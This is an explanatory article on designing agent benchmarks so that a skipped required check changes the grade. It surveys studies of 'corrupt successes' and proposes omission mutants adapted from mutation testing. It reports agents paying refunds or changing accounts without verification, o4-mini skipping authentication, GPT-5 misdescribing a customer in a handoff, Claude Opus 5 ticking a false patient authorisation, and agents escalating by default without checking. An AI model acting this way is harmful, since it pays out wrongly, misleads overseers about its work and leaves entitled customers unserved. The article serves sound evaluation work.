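# Designing agent benchmarks in which skipping a required check changes the result

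## How agents are graded and why a skipped check can go unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It reads a request, calls functions that look up information or change things, reads the results, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. An agent benchmark is a set of test tasks and a grader, which is a program or model that marks each run as a pass or a fail. Developers use the scores to track progress, and companies can use them to help decide whether an agent is ready to handle payments or customer accounts.

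A required check is an action that gathers information and that the instructions oblige the agent to take before or after another action, such as confirming that a customer owns an order before refunding it, or reading a file back after writing it. Each check reveals a condition, meaning a fact about the environment, such as whether the order is still within the refund window. An agent can skip a required check and still get full marks if the check would have passed anyway in that task. Benchmark designers can guard against this by building variants, which are copies of a task with a deliberate change to the starting state, the tools or the events, so that every required check decides the result in at least one variant. They can use methods from software testing to build these variants.

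### The parts of a benchmark

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) divides a customer-service benchmark into a domain, such as an airline or a shop, and a set of tasks within it. The domain includes a database, tools the agent uses to read and change it, and a policy document containing rules and procedures. Each task adds a description of what the user wants, a starting state for the database, and a statement of how the agent should behave.

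A second language model usually plays the user. It receives the instruction ("you bought a lamp and want your money back") and reveals the request over several messages, so the agent has to work out what the customer needs from the conversation. Some tools only read data, while others write it. For example, the retail domain of the benchmark τ-bench has 500 users, 1,000 orders, six read tools and seven write tools (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ²-Bench*, 2025).

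### Outcome grading and trajectory grading

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. When a conversation ends, the τ-bench grader compares the final database with the target state that correct handling of the request would produce. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's messages for particular information. Comparing databases is outcome grading, which scores a run by its final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. Trajectory grading scores the recorded sequence of actions, observations and messages.

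Outcome grading is exact, takes few resources, and does not penalize an agent for finding a different but acceptable route, as trajectory grading easily can. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a rule requiring agents at a simulated support desk to use their tools in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 runs in which an injected fault had replaced the policy lookup with a second look at the order, and it raised no false alarms on scripted correct runs. It also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the desk's ordinary rule checker had passed. Further judgment is needed to tell which of those 27 contained real lapses and which differed harmlessly.

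A benchmark can also report separate results for final state and procedure. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents read source files, inspect existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result on an installation of GitLab, a platform for hosting software projects. The prompt already contains the text of the issue and the report, so an agent that never opens a source file can still produce the correct final state and pass on that measure while failing on procedure.

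The successors to τ-bench expanded the benchmark more than they changed its reliance on the final state. In τ²-bench, from June 2025, the simulated user also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. A program assembles the tasks in its new telecom domain from functions that break something, tool calls that repair it, and assertions that the final state must satisfy. The program also confirms that the problem persists until every repair call has run, which guarantees that each repair matters. This guarantee doesn't cover diagnostic lookups, since a scripted solution can omit them and still fix the phone. Barres and colleagues list action matching, which searches the trajectory for required calls, among five criteria that a task may use, but the telecom tasks use only the assertions.

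Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice conversations, corrections to older tasks and a banking domain. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, in which the policy is spread over 698 documents that the agent has to search, and each of the 97 tasks has a target database state. The UK government's reimplementation, Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, scores most banking tasks by replaying the required actions to build the expected database and comparing it with the one the agent left. For the rest, it checks that the agent performed the required actions.

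Some steps in the banking procedure write to the database. The sample solutions that Shi and colleagues print all begin with a call that logs the customer's identity verification. In one of them, the agent must also ask why the customer wants to close a credit card and log the reason before it waives the annual fee. Outcome grading can therefore catch a skipped check if the designer makes the check write to the database, which ordinary lookups do not do.

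### A refund desk

Suppose a shop runs a refund desk, a simplified version of Mohammadi's. The policy allows a refund only if four conditions hold, and the agent must check all four before paying. If any of them fails, the agent must pass the case to a human and pay nothing. The refund tool will pay any amount the agent enters, on any order.

| Condition | What the agent must read | The example order | If the condition is false and the agent pays anyway |
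|---|---|---|---|
| The customer owns the order | Customer record and order record | Same customer on both | Someone collects money for another person's purchase |
| The order is within the refund window | Order date and policy | Bought 12 days ago, window of 30 days | The shop pays for a return it could have refused |
| The item is refundable | Policy entry for the item | A lamp, refundable | The shop refunds a final-sale item |
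| No refund has been paid | Refund record | Empty | The shop pays twice |

A customer writes in, gives the order number and asks for the $80 back. In one run, the agent makes all four checks, finds nothing wrong, refunds the $80 and tells the customer. In another run, the agent takes the order number and price from the customer's message, refunds the $80 straight away and sends the same reply.

Both runs leave the same database, with one new refund of $80 against the order and everything else as it was. The reason is mechanical. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications, and in their formal model only a write moves the environment to a new state:

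$$E_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(E_t, A_t^W)$$

Here $E_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $A_t^W$ is the agent's write at that step, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the rule that turns one state into the next. A read gives the agent an observation but does not change $E_t$. Removing the four reads from the careful run leaves its writes unchanged, so the final state is also unchanged. A grader that checks only the final state therefore cannot tell the runs apart.

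*SABER* (2025) split the actions in τ-bench runs into those that change state and those that gather information, and found that deviations in the state-changing actions were the decisive predictors of failure. Across three models, each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55 to 92% in the airline domain and by 87 to 96% in retail. A grader that compares databases would produce much the same pattern even if every omitted lookup were a serious lapse, because a missing lookup lowers the score only when it leads to a wrong write. The results therefore don't show that lookups matter less.

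### Why the score does not move

Skipping a required check can leave the score unchanged when the condition being checked happens to hold, the tool enforces the rule itself, another fact masks the omission, or the grading does not cover the place where the effect appears.

In the lamp example, the condition happens to hold, and such cases are probably common. Koren and colleagues had two judge models identify the policy rules that each of the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench violates. The averages were 0.38 and 0.60 violations per task. Even on the higher count, at least 40% of the tasks violate no rule, and an agent that assumed eligibility in those tasks would mostly be right. At Mohammadi's desk, assuming eligibility is not always enough, because the eligibility check also returns the amount that the agent may refund. Mohammadi deleted the check from 50 correct runs and had each one refund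 the full order total. That amount was correct in the 25 runs on full-price refunds but too high in the 25 where a restocking fee applied.

Tools that enforce rules can hide a skipped check even when the condition being checked is false. Suppose the refund tool looked up the purchase date and returned an error for any order outside the window. An agent that had never checked the date would attempt the refund, get the error and pass the case to a human. The final database would be the same as if the agent had checked. Gupta's test system has a similar safeguard. It prevents duplicate writes, so an agent that repeats a write without checking whether the first one went through is less likely to create two issues. How much this matters depends on where the agent will be deployed. If the live refund tool has the same guard, skipping the check causes little more than a failed call. If the live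 tool accepts every request, the benchmark has credited the agent for a safeguard that only the test environment had. Mohammadi deliberately made the refund tool permissive, reasoning that a real payments interface would also refund an unchecked order.

A less obvious problem is masking, where a second reason to decline a refund hides a skipped check. Say the lamp is 45 days old and the shop has already refunded it. An agent that reads only the refund record will correctly decline, and the result won't show that it never checked the date. An order with two things wrong is therefore a weaker test of either check than an order with one. An agent that declines everything gets every invalid order right. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline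 tasks, because the benchmark includes deliberately impossible requests for which doing nothing counts as success.

Two mistakes can also cancel. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, describe a tax case from DeonticBench, a benchmark of reasoning over statutes, in which the reference program counts the taxpayer's father as a dependent twice and leaves out the taxpayer's own exemption. Each exemption is worth $2,000, so the total comes to the correct $4,000 and the scorer accepts the answer. The fault came to light when they removed the duplicate and nothing else: the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax changed. (Deleting one check at a time from a correct run is the equivalent test for agents.)

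Finally, skipping a check may change something that the grader doesn't examine. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated workplace, has a task in which the agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai gave the official grader constructed replies that had the right totals but omitted or reversed the budget judgment, and these got full credit. An agent that never compared the cost with the budget would therefore lose no credit. Similarly, the refund agent that skipped the date check might tell the customer that the order is within the window, but this claim would not affect the grade if the grader checks only the database.

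Sometimes the target state is wrong. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a curated version of the benchmark from Princeton, keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some of the others were excluded because their answer keys included certificates for customers who did not meet the required preconditions. An agent that checked the preconditions and acted on the result would fail those tasks. Sierra corrected many tasks for τ³-bench, and EvalScope's *tau3 bench* counts more than 75 fixes.

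### Why the omission matters in deployment

The task's author made the lamp order valid, but nobody vets the orders that reach a live refund desk. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of live refund requests fail at least one of the four conditions. An agent that makes every check and an agent that makes none can both score 100% on a test set of valid orders. Over 10,000 live requests, however, the agent that checks nothing would pay 400 refunds it should have refused. The 4% may also rise once people learn that the desk pays without checking.

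The banking tasks in τ³-bench include a case where the starting state does expose a skipped check. The agent opens a dispute over a transaction, and the system reports that the dispute is still under review. The simulated customer then says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the credits. Many agents applied the credits without verifying the claim, and failed. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of the failures they analysed to trusting users in this way. If the task had been written so that the customer's claim was true, the same agents could have skipped the check and passed.

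Cao and colleagues call a success corrupt when the agent reaches the correct final state but violates a mandatory constraint. Besides skipped checks, the category covers agents that misstate policy or invent data. A judge model classified between 27% and 78% of reported τ-bench successes as corrupt. Cao and colleagues consider this a deployment risk for agents that handle payments, personal data and policy enforcement, because an agent that bypasses an authorisation step gets the same score as one that follows every step.

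## How often agents pass after skipping required steps

Researchers who re-examined passing runs found procedural faults in 11% to 83% of them. The range is wide mainly because they counted different faults. Their totals include skipped checks, false statements to customers, messages in the wrong format and actions that the policy forbids. No study reports a rate for skipped checks alone, but the closest counts range from about 5% to 18% of passing runs.

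### Faults behind a passing score

Cao and colleagues counted corrupt successes in runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each of which attempted every airline and retail task in τ-bench four times. They also used GPT-5 as the judge, giving it the policy, the reference solution and the whole transcript. The judge checked whether the agent's actions complied with the policy and whether the agent described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. A run counted as a corrupt success if it reached the right final state but failed any of these six checks.

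| Model and domain | Runs that passed | Runs that passed with no violation | Corrupt share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The ranking also changes on retail tasks, where Mistral beats Kimi by the ordinary score but falls well behind when corrupt runs count as failures.

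In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) checked 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini against the agents' own instructions. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn the system prompt and tool descriptions into a list of checkable rules, then makes further model calls to compare each run with the list. Of the 58 Claude runs with full marks, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. The 83% is not an estimate for current agents or for the benchmark as a whole, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and a script picked the runs to balance tasks, complexity and outcomes.

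Models from 2026 break rules too. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) puts the agent in the role of a patient advocate in 47 cases based on real ones. The agent might have to find out which insurer will pay for a walker, get a prescription and place the order. As the agent takes each action, a program checks whether it has the necessary permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs in all. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. The benchmark includes only cases for which a verifier had found a way to reach every required outcome without breaking a rule.

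Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome most often, in 82% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all models, the share of runs that broke a rule, of the runs that reached every outcome, rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. Agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort. When the same model finished the same case once with a violation and once without, the run with the violation took six more steps on average. When models reasoned less, they also got worse at following rules more than at reaching outcomes. With Muse Spark 1.2 on its minimal reasoning setting, the share of runs that reached every outcome fell by 8.5 percentage points, while the share that also kept every rule fell by 27 points.

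Grading only the final answer hides similar faults in data analysis. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has agents answer questions about sensor readings from buildings and heating systems. The simulated user often leaves out a detail at first and later revises the request, so the agent has to ask, look up the right sensor and carry the new information forward. A program checks the tool calls, intermediate results and cited evidence as well as the answer. Of 216 runs that failed this check, 123 (57%) passed the final-answer part. Another 889 runs passed every part, so grading only the answer would have passed about 1,010 runs, about 12% of which failed another part of the check.

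Some of these agents ran a check on the wrong thing. In one type of task, the agent had to find the top-ranked sensor for a month and then inspect the quality of that sensor's data. In all 41 passing runs that Kim and Lee compared, the agent inspected the top-ranked sensor, but in 28 of 40 failing runs it inspected a different one. A grader that only checked whether the record contained a quality inspection would have accepted those 28 runs.

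*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and are graded by tests. It scored each run on how closely it resembled other successful runs of the same task and on how steadily it moved from reading code to editing and testing. It calls the 122 runs (10.7%) with the lowest scores "lucky passes". The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A low score can mean repeated guessing, an incomplete fix or an unusual but sound approach, so the 10.7% does not measure how often agents broke rules.

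### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent can therefore get full marks for refusing a request without looking anything up, although the figure doesn't measure how often working agents skip checks.

Cao and colleagues found that working agents can pass tasks that require leaving the database unchanged for poor reasons. In one task, a customer falsely claims gold membership and demands compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the customer's record, which showed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human with a summary that described a gold member. The run passed because the grader checked only that the agent had made the lookup and left the database unchanged. In another task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket but offered a new booking instead. The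 simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. The run passed only because the conversation ended early, since a new booking would have changed the database and failed the run.

Some passes on coding tasks are similarly suspect. Sahoo and colleagues describe two runs that passed on the same bug in *requests*, a Python library, even though the agent never edited the source code. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching, while GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug. Either the unrepaired code passes the tests or the records of these runs are incomplete.

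### Errors by the judge

Language models make mistakes as judges, and false alarms would inflate the count of violations, so Cao and colleagues checked their judge's decisions. A program compared runs with the expected actions and confirmed 90% of 238 flags for actions the agent should not have taken. People confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 other judgements. The researchers then read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and upheld 124. Dropping the seven errors lowers the corrupt share of airline passes by two or three points for each model, to about 25% for GPT-5, 36% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral.

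These tests measured how often the judge raised false alarms but not how often it missed violations, so the true shares could be higher. Omissions are probably easier to miss than false statements, because a judge has to notice that something is absent.

There is less evidence for AgentPex. Annotators reviewed 15 of its judgements and agreed with all 13 violations among them, but the sample came from the telecom domain and covered only the rules on what the agent may write. The sample left out the rules on the order of steps, which would cover a check required before an action.

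BABA-Bench has no judge model, but it uses a language model to translate the agent's requests into operations that the program can check. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this translator on requests from the verified routes, but did not measure its accuracy on the evaluated runs. A mistranslation could therefore be counted as a breach. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the result, because in 68% of the model-and-case pairs with a permission failure, the failure appeared in at least two of the three attempts. The benchmark also leaves out 134 rules of conduct that would have needed a judge, which lowers the count of breaches.

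Kim and Lee's grader is also a program, and people who read the transcripts did not clearly confirm its stricter verdicts. Two reviewers sampled 31 of the runs it had failed, and both found the agent's answers acceptable in 30 of them, which is consistent with the faults lying outside the answers. But when the reviewers judged whether runs met all their obligations, they used different standards and agreed on only one of 87.

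### Ambiguous policies

A judge can apply a policy consistently and still be unfair if the policy has more than one reasonable reading. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench for loopholes, points where the text is silent, contradictory or vague enough to justify more than one action. Cao found 17, five of which affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Agents passed those seven tasks 37% of the time, compared with 51% for the other airline tasks.

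One clause tells the agent to offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents consistently took this to mean that the customer must first change or cancel, so they withheld the compensation certificate that the reference solution grants. In the two tasks that depend on this clause, agents passed once in 24 runs. The policy also forbids changing the flight on a basic economy ticket but allows an upgrade to a better cabin, and it doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. Sierra revised all seven tasks for τ³-bench but left the policy text unchanged. It set opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the upgrade question.

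Cao distinguishes loopholes from plain errors, where the reference solution contradicts the policy on any reading. Princeton's cleaned version of the airline tasks removed some of these errors. They matter for the corrupt-success figures because a faulty reference solution means an agent can pass the task only by breaking the policy.

Loopholes lowered scores by making defensible actions fail. They could also inflate the corrupt-success figures if a judge flagged a defensible action in a run that passed. Both studies used the same three models with four attempts per task and report matching airline success rates, so they probably share their runs. Agents passed the seven affected tasks 31 times. Even if the judge wrongly flagged all 31 passes, leaving them out would still give a corrupt share in the airline domain of 21% for GPT-5, 29% for Kimi and 76% for Mistral.

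The retail domain's policy has two gaps, but they affect no tasks because the tools reject the disputed actions. The share of corrupt successes in retail is still about the same as in the airline domain for GPT-5 and Mistral, and higher for Kimi. This suggests that ambiguity in the policy doesn't cause most of the corrupt successes.

### How many of the faults are skipped checks

Judge errors and ambiguous policies therefore explain only a small part of the corrupt-success totals. A larger problem is that most of the faults counted are not skipped checks. The table gives the closest count of skipped checks that each study allows.

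| Study | Nearest count of skipped checks | Share | What blurs the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 50 airline passes with an action or decision against policy | At most 17% of about 295 passes | Includes forbidden actions and needless transfers |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 126 completed runs with an evidence failure | 14% of 921 | Includes statements that contradict known evidence |
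| Vasudevan and colleagues | 164 completed runs without a necessary permission | 18% of 921 | Consent gives authority as well as information |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 57 lucky passes with no verification step | 5% of 1,136 passes | Leaves out passes with higher scores |
| Sharma and colleagues | 7 cases of skipped authentication by o4-mini | Unknown for passing runs | Counted over 140 runs, both passing and failing |

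Cao and colleagues gave their judge a specific code for a missing required check, but they report it only within policy compliance, which also covers forbidden actions and wrong decisions. So 17% is an upper limit on the skipped checks that the judge detected. The actual share is probably well below that, since their published examples of this category are mostly improper offers of compensation, unauthorised changes and unnecessary transfers. Misstated policy was the more common fault, with 58 cases in the same runs.

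One kind of formatting breach makes up most of the AgentPex total. In 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn. The instructions forbid this, but it doesn't skip a step. Sharma and colleagues also report 30 skipped verifications by Claude. In one example, the agent cancels two duplicate bookings and doesn't recheck the reservations. That check came from a plan that AgentPex had a model write for the task, so it is doubtful that it was required. The seven cases of skipped authentication are clearer examples of skipping a required step, because o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying who they were.

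BABA-Bench best separates skipped checks from other failures because it records evidence failures, permission failures and prohibited actions separately, although one run can fall under several headings. Evidence failures come closest to skipped checks. In the most common evidence failure, the agent acted before it had the evidence it needed. Permission failures are harder to classify, because asking a patient for consent both gathers information and creates the authority to act.

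In coding, Sahoo and colleagues flagged 94.3% of the 122 lucky passes for missing verification, but their own breakdown shows that only 57 of the 122 (47%) contained no verification step. Their quality score also falls when a run leaves out a stage, so unverified runs were more likely to be counted as lucky passes. They judged runs against good engineering practice, which may differ from what the agents' instructions required. The clearest cases are 19 passes in which the agent made a repair in eight steps or fewer and stopped without testing it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of them.

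The evidence shows that agents do pass after skipping required checks, and that models from 2026 still do so. It is too uneven to give a general rate, and it doesn't show how many of the omissions were harmless.

In one BABA-Bench case, a patient wants a mobility scooter, and the agent has to fill in a consent form for the patient's doctor. All 16 runs that reached every required outcome put a false patient authorisation on the form. In the run that Vasudevan and colleagues print, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed when the permission ends and how to revoke it, without asking the patient. The simulated patient could have confirmed this, so skipping the question did not change the outcome. None of these studies made such an unchecked condition false and ran the agent again, so nobody knows how many of the passing runs would then have failed.

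## Deleting one check at a time from a correct run

Without running any agents, a benchmark designer can find out which skipped checks a benchmark would catch by taking a correct run, deleting one required check and grading the result. If the edited run still passes, an agent that skips the same check can pass too. The idea comes from mutation testing, which measures how good a set of software tests is.

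### Mutation testing

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described mutation testing in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A faulty program can pass its tests if they are too weak to reveal the fault. To measure how well the tests reveal faults, a tester makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault into each, and runs the tests on every copy. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which each faulty copy is called a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if their output differs from that for the original program; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

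Suppose a program approves refunds when `days <= 30`, and a mutant has `days < 30` instead. Tests on orders that are 12 and 45 days old give the same answers for both, so the mutant survives. The tester can learn from this that the tests need an order exactly 30 days old, which kills the mutant because the original approves the refund and the mutant refuses it.

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward used small faults for two reasons. Competent programmers usually write programs that are nearly right, and tests sensitive enough to catch small faults tend to catch larger ones too. Later research gives some support for using mutants this way. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, cite a 2014 study by René Just and colleagues, which found that detection of mutants correlates with detection of real faults.

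The same method can test a grader. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes Questioner, a tool for programming courses that makes mutants of the teacher's solution and treats them as wrong student submissions. It works out how many random inputs the automatic grader needs to tell every mutant from the correct answer. An agent benchmark can do the same with a correct run in place of the teacher's solution.

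### Omission mutants

In an agent benchmark, the counterpart of the program in mutation testing is the reference procedure, a script that makes every required check and acts on the results. An omission mutant is a run of this script with one check deleted, which continues as if the check had passed. These mutants test the benchmark itself, including its starting states, tools and grader.

To make an omission mutant, the designer has to delete the check from the script and run the script again. Cutting the line from a transcript isn't enough, because skipping a check can change the steps that follow. When an order is too old, for example, the reference run reads the date and hands the case to a human. The mutant never reads the date, so it goes on to the next check and pays if the remaining checks pass. Mohammadi's fault injector edits the list of tool calls at one step and replays it in a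 fresh copy of the environment, so that every result comes from the tools.

If later steps use a value that the check returned, the designer also has to decide what the mutant will use instead. If a language model plays the customer, the designer has to script the customer's lines too, or the mutant might fail because the conversation went differently.

### When a check is decisive

Let $R$ be the reference procedure and $R_{-c}$ its omission mutant for check $c$. Let $G(R,s)$ be the grade that $R$ gets in variant $s$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Check $c$ is decisive in variant $s$ when the reference procedure passes there and the mutant fails:

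$$D(c,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G(R,s)=1 \text{ and } G(R_{-c},s)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first condition protects against broken variants. If a variant has the wrong target state, as some of the original τ-bench airline tasks did, the reference procedure and all its mutants may fail. Without the first condition, every check in that variant would then count as decisive.

For a set of checks $C$ and a set of variants $S$, the share of checks that are decisive in at least one variant is

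$$K(S)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{s\in S}D(c,s)$$

The maximum is 1 if the check is decisive in any variant and 0 otherwise, so a check counts only once even if it is decisive in several variants.

Suppose the refund desk benchmark compares final databases and contains only the valid lamp order, and the designer tries four variants of it. The table shows $D(c,s)$ for each combination.

| Check deleted | Valid lamp order | Another customer's order | Order 45 days old | Final-sale item | 45 days old and already refunded |
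|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer owns the order | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order is within the window | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item is refundable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No earlier refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the valid order, all four mutants pay $80, as the reference run does, so the share of decisive checks is 0 out of 4. When the order belongs to someone else, the reference run pays nothing. The mutant without the ownership check finds nothing wrong in its other three checks and pays, so it fails. The other three mutants still check ownership, pass the case to a human and get full marks.

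The last column is all zeros because either of the two defects is enough for a decline, so every mutant still declines. Across the five versions, three of the four checks (75%) are decisive at least once, and the exception is the check for an earlier refund. Adding an order whose only defect is an earlier refund would bring the share to 100%.

Filling in the table takes 25 scripted runs, five of the reference procedure and 20 of the mutants. None uses a model, so one run per cell is enough.

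### Deleting the eligibility check at a simulated support desk

Mohammadi's support desk shows that the effect of deleting a check can depend heavily on the assumptions used to build the mutant. The desk has seven tools, and the reference run is a six-step script. The script looks up the customer, the order and the item's policy, calls an eligibility tool, pays the refund or escalates to a human, and replies. The eligibility tool decides whether a refund is due and returns the authorised amount. Two of the six task scenarios end in a refund and four in an escalation.

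The injector has six types of fault, with 50 faulty runs of each. One type deletes the eligibility check described earlier, and the run refunds the full order total. Mohammadi used this fault only where a refund was due. The rows for the other scenarios follow from the tool descriptions.

| Scenario | Correct ending | After deleting the eligibility check |
|---|---|---|
| Full-price refund | Refund the order total | Same outcome in all 25 runs |
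| Restocking fee of 5%, 10% or 15% | Refund the total minus the fee | Refund too large in all 25 runs |
| Window expired, item not refundable, or another customer's order | Escalate | The tool would pay a refund that is not due |
| Order already refunded | Escalate | The tool would reject the refund, so the outcome depends on what the run does next |

The 25 failures under a restocking fee depend on using the order total as the replacement amount. The agent had already read the item's policy, which includes the fee, and an agent that worked out the reduced amount from it would have paid correctly without the eligibility check. An omission mutant therefore represents only one kind of careless agent, and the designer should state which value the mutant uses and why.

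Real agents can also skip a check and assume that it failed. Mohammadi had a small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, handle 60 cases at the same desk. In 17 of the 47 runs that passed the desk's ordinary rules, the agent escalated without checking eligibility. The outcome was right because those cases called for escalation. None of the 60 runs contained the injected fault, a refund without the check.

The valid order is the useful test for an agent that escalates by default, because escalating would leave a legitimate customer without a refund. A designer can simulate this habit with a second set of mutants that continue as if the deleted check had failed. All four of these mutants would fail on the refund desk's valid lamp order, so that order is worth keeping even though its column in the table is all zeros.

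### What must happen for an omission to be caught

A test reveals a software fault only if the run reaches the fault, the fault changes the program's state, and the change spreads to an output that the test examines. Likewise, an omitted check changes the result only if the run reaches the point where the check was due, then proceeds differently from the reference run, and the difference reaches the grader.

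The order that is 45 days old and already refunded can fail to meet these conditions in two ways. Suppose the reference procedure checks the date before the refund record and stops at the first problem. If the refund-record check is deleted, the run stops at the date check and never reaches the point where the deleted check was due. If the date check is deleted, the run passes that point but then finds the earlier refund and escalates, as the reference run does, so both cells in the table are 0. Even when the actions differ, a refund tool that rejects old orders or a grader that ignores the agent's messages can keep the difference from affecting the grade.

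Xu and Tao measured where faults disappeared in a test suite for chat software. The software rebuilds a conversation from events that may arrive twice or out of order, and each test replays a fixed sequence of events. After finalizing a suite of 12 tests, they obtained ten mutants (deliberately faulty versions of the software) from a reader who knew what the tests were for but had not seen the event sequences. The suite detected five of the ten mutants.

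They then compared the internal state of each surviving mutant with that of the correct program, step by step. In three mutants, the faulty code ran but always computed the same values as the correct code. One of these ignored case when comparing session names, but no two names in the tests differed only by case. The other two surviving mutants corrupted the internal state, but no test checked the part they corrupted.

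Stricter assertions could not have caught the first three faults on the existing inputs. Xu and Tao predicted which new input would expose each of the five surviving mutants, wrote those inputs and reused the old assertions. The old assertions then caught all five mutants, as predicted. This supports the diagnosis that the inputs were at fault, but it doesn't show how the suite would do on new faults, because the new inputs were designed around these five. Benchmark designers can diagnose omission mutants in the same way. If a mutant behaves exactly like the reference run, the starting state has to change. If it behaves differently and still passes, the problem is in the tools or the grader.

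This is close to the distinction between weak and strong mutation, which William Howden introduced in 1982. Under weak mutation, a mutant counts as killed if the program's state differs immediately after the faulty part runs. Strong mutation requires the final output to differ. For an agent, a weak kill means the mutant's later actions differ from those of the reference run, and a strong kill means its grade differs. Decisiveness, as defined above, is the strong version. A designer can find weak kills by comparing two lists of tool calls, without running the grader.

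A mutant can be a strong kill for one grader and survive another. In the 25 runs with a restocking fee, a grader that checks the refund amount detects the error. But the injector kept the original reply, which gives the correct amount, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply gets the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. This is partly an artefact of the injector, since the real agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. Rewriting the reply to match the mutant's actions would make the mutants more realistic.

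### Checks whose deletion never matters

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program on every input, so no test can kill them. In a benchmark, an omission mutant is equivalent if it gets the same grade as the reference procedure from every starting state the designer would allow.

The policy lookup at Mohammadi's desk is a likely example. In 50 of the faulty runs, the injector replaced the lookup with a second look at the order, and in another 50 it requested the policy for a product that doesn't exist. All 100 runs still ended in the correct refund or escalation. The eligibility tool applies the policy itself, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the agent has read it. The customer and order lookups appear redundant for the same reason. If so, the eligibility check is the only one of the four information-gathering steps that can change the result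 under outcome grading, and adding scenarios wouldn't change this while the tools stay the same.

Whether such a check is needed depends on why deleting it has no effect. Another check may supply the same information, a tool may enforce the rule, or the condition it tests may always be true in that environment. The check may also serve a purpose that the grader ignores, such as leaving a record for auditors or allowing the agent to explain a refusal accurately. In that case, the designer should keep the requirement and grade it from the trajectory. If the condition is always true, the designer should ask whether it will also always be true where the agent is deployed.

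If two checks reveal the same fact, deleting either one is harmless, but deleting both may not be. At this desk, an agent could work out a restocking fee from the policy or get the right amount from the eligibility tool, but an agent that skips both has no source for the fee. Testing only single deletions would suggest that each check is dispensable, so designers should also delete overlapping checks in pairs.

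A surviving mutant is also easy to mistake for an equivalent one. Before fixing their test suite, Xu and Tao removed the code that discards duplicate events, and the mutant survived all 11 tests, including two meant to cover duplicates. A separate guard was rejecting the same events because their sequence numbers were out of date. A duplicate with no sequence number, carrying text to append to a message, exposed the mutant, so it was not equivalent. An omission mutant that survives because of a second safeguard might likewise fail in a case that the safeguard doesn't cover.

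*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applied ten kinds of edit, including deleted statements, to code that had passed formal verification. Of the 492 mutants that compiled, 96 also passed verification. An AI agent sorted these survivors and judged only ten to be equivalent to the original. In 25 others, the edit was in code whose output another component checks, and in 32 it made the program reject more than necessary, which the specification allowed. Five exposed a gap in how the program reported its verdicts, which led to a repair. Survival alone is weak evidence that a check is redundant, though the proportions may be quite different for agent benchmarks.

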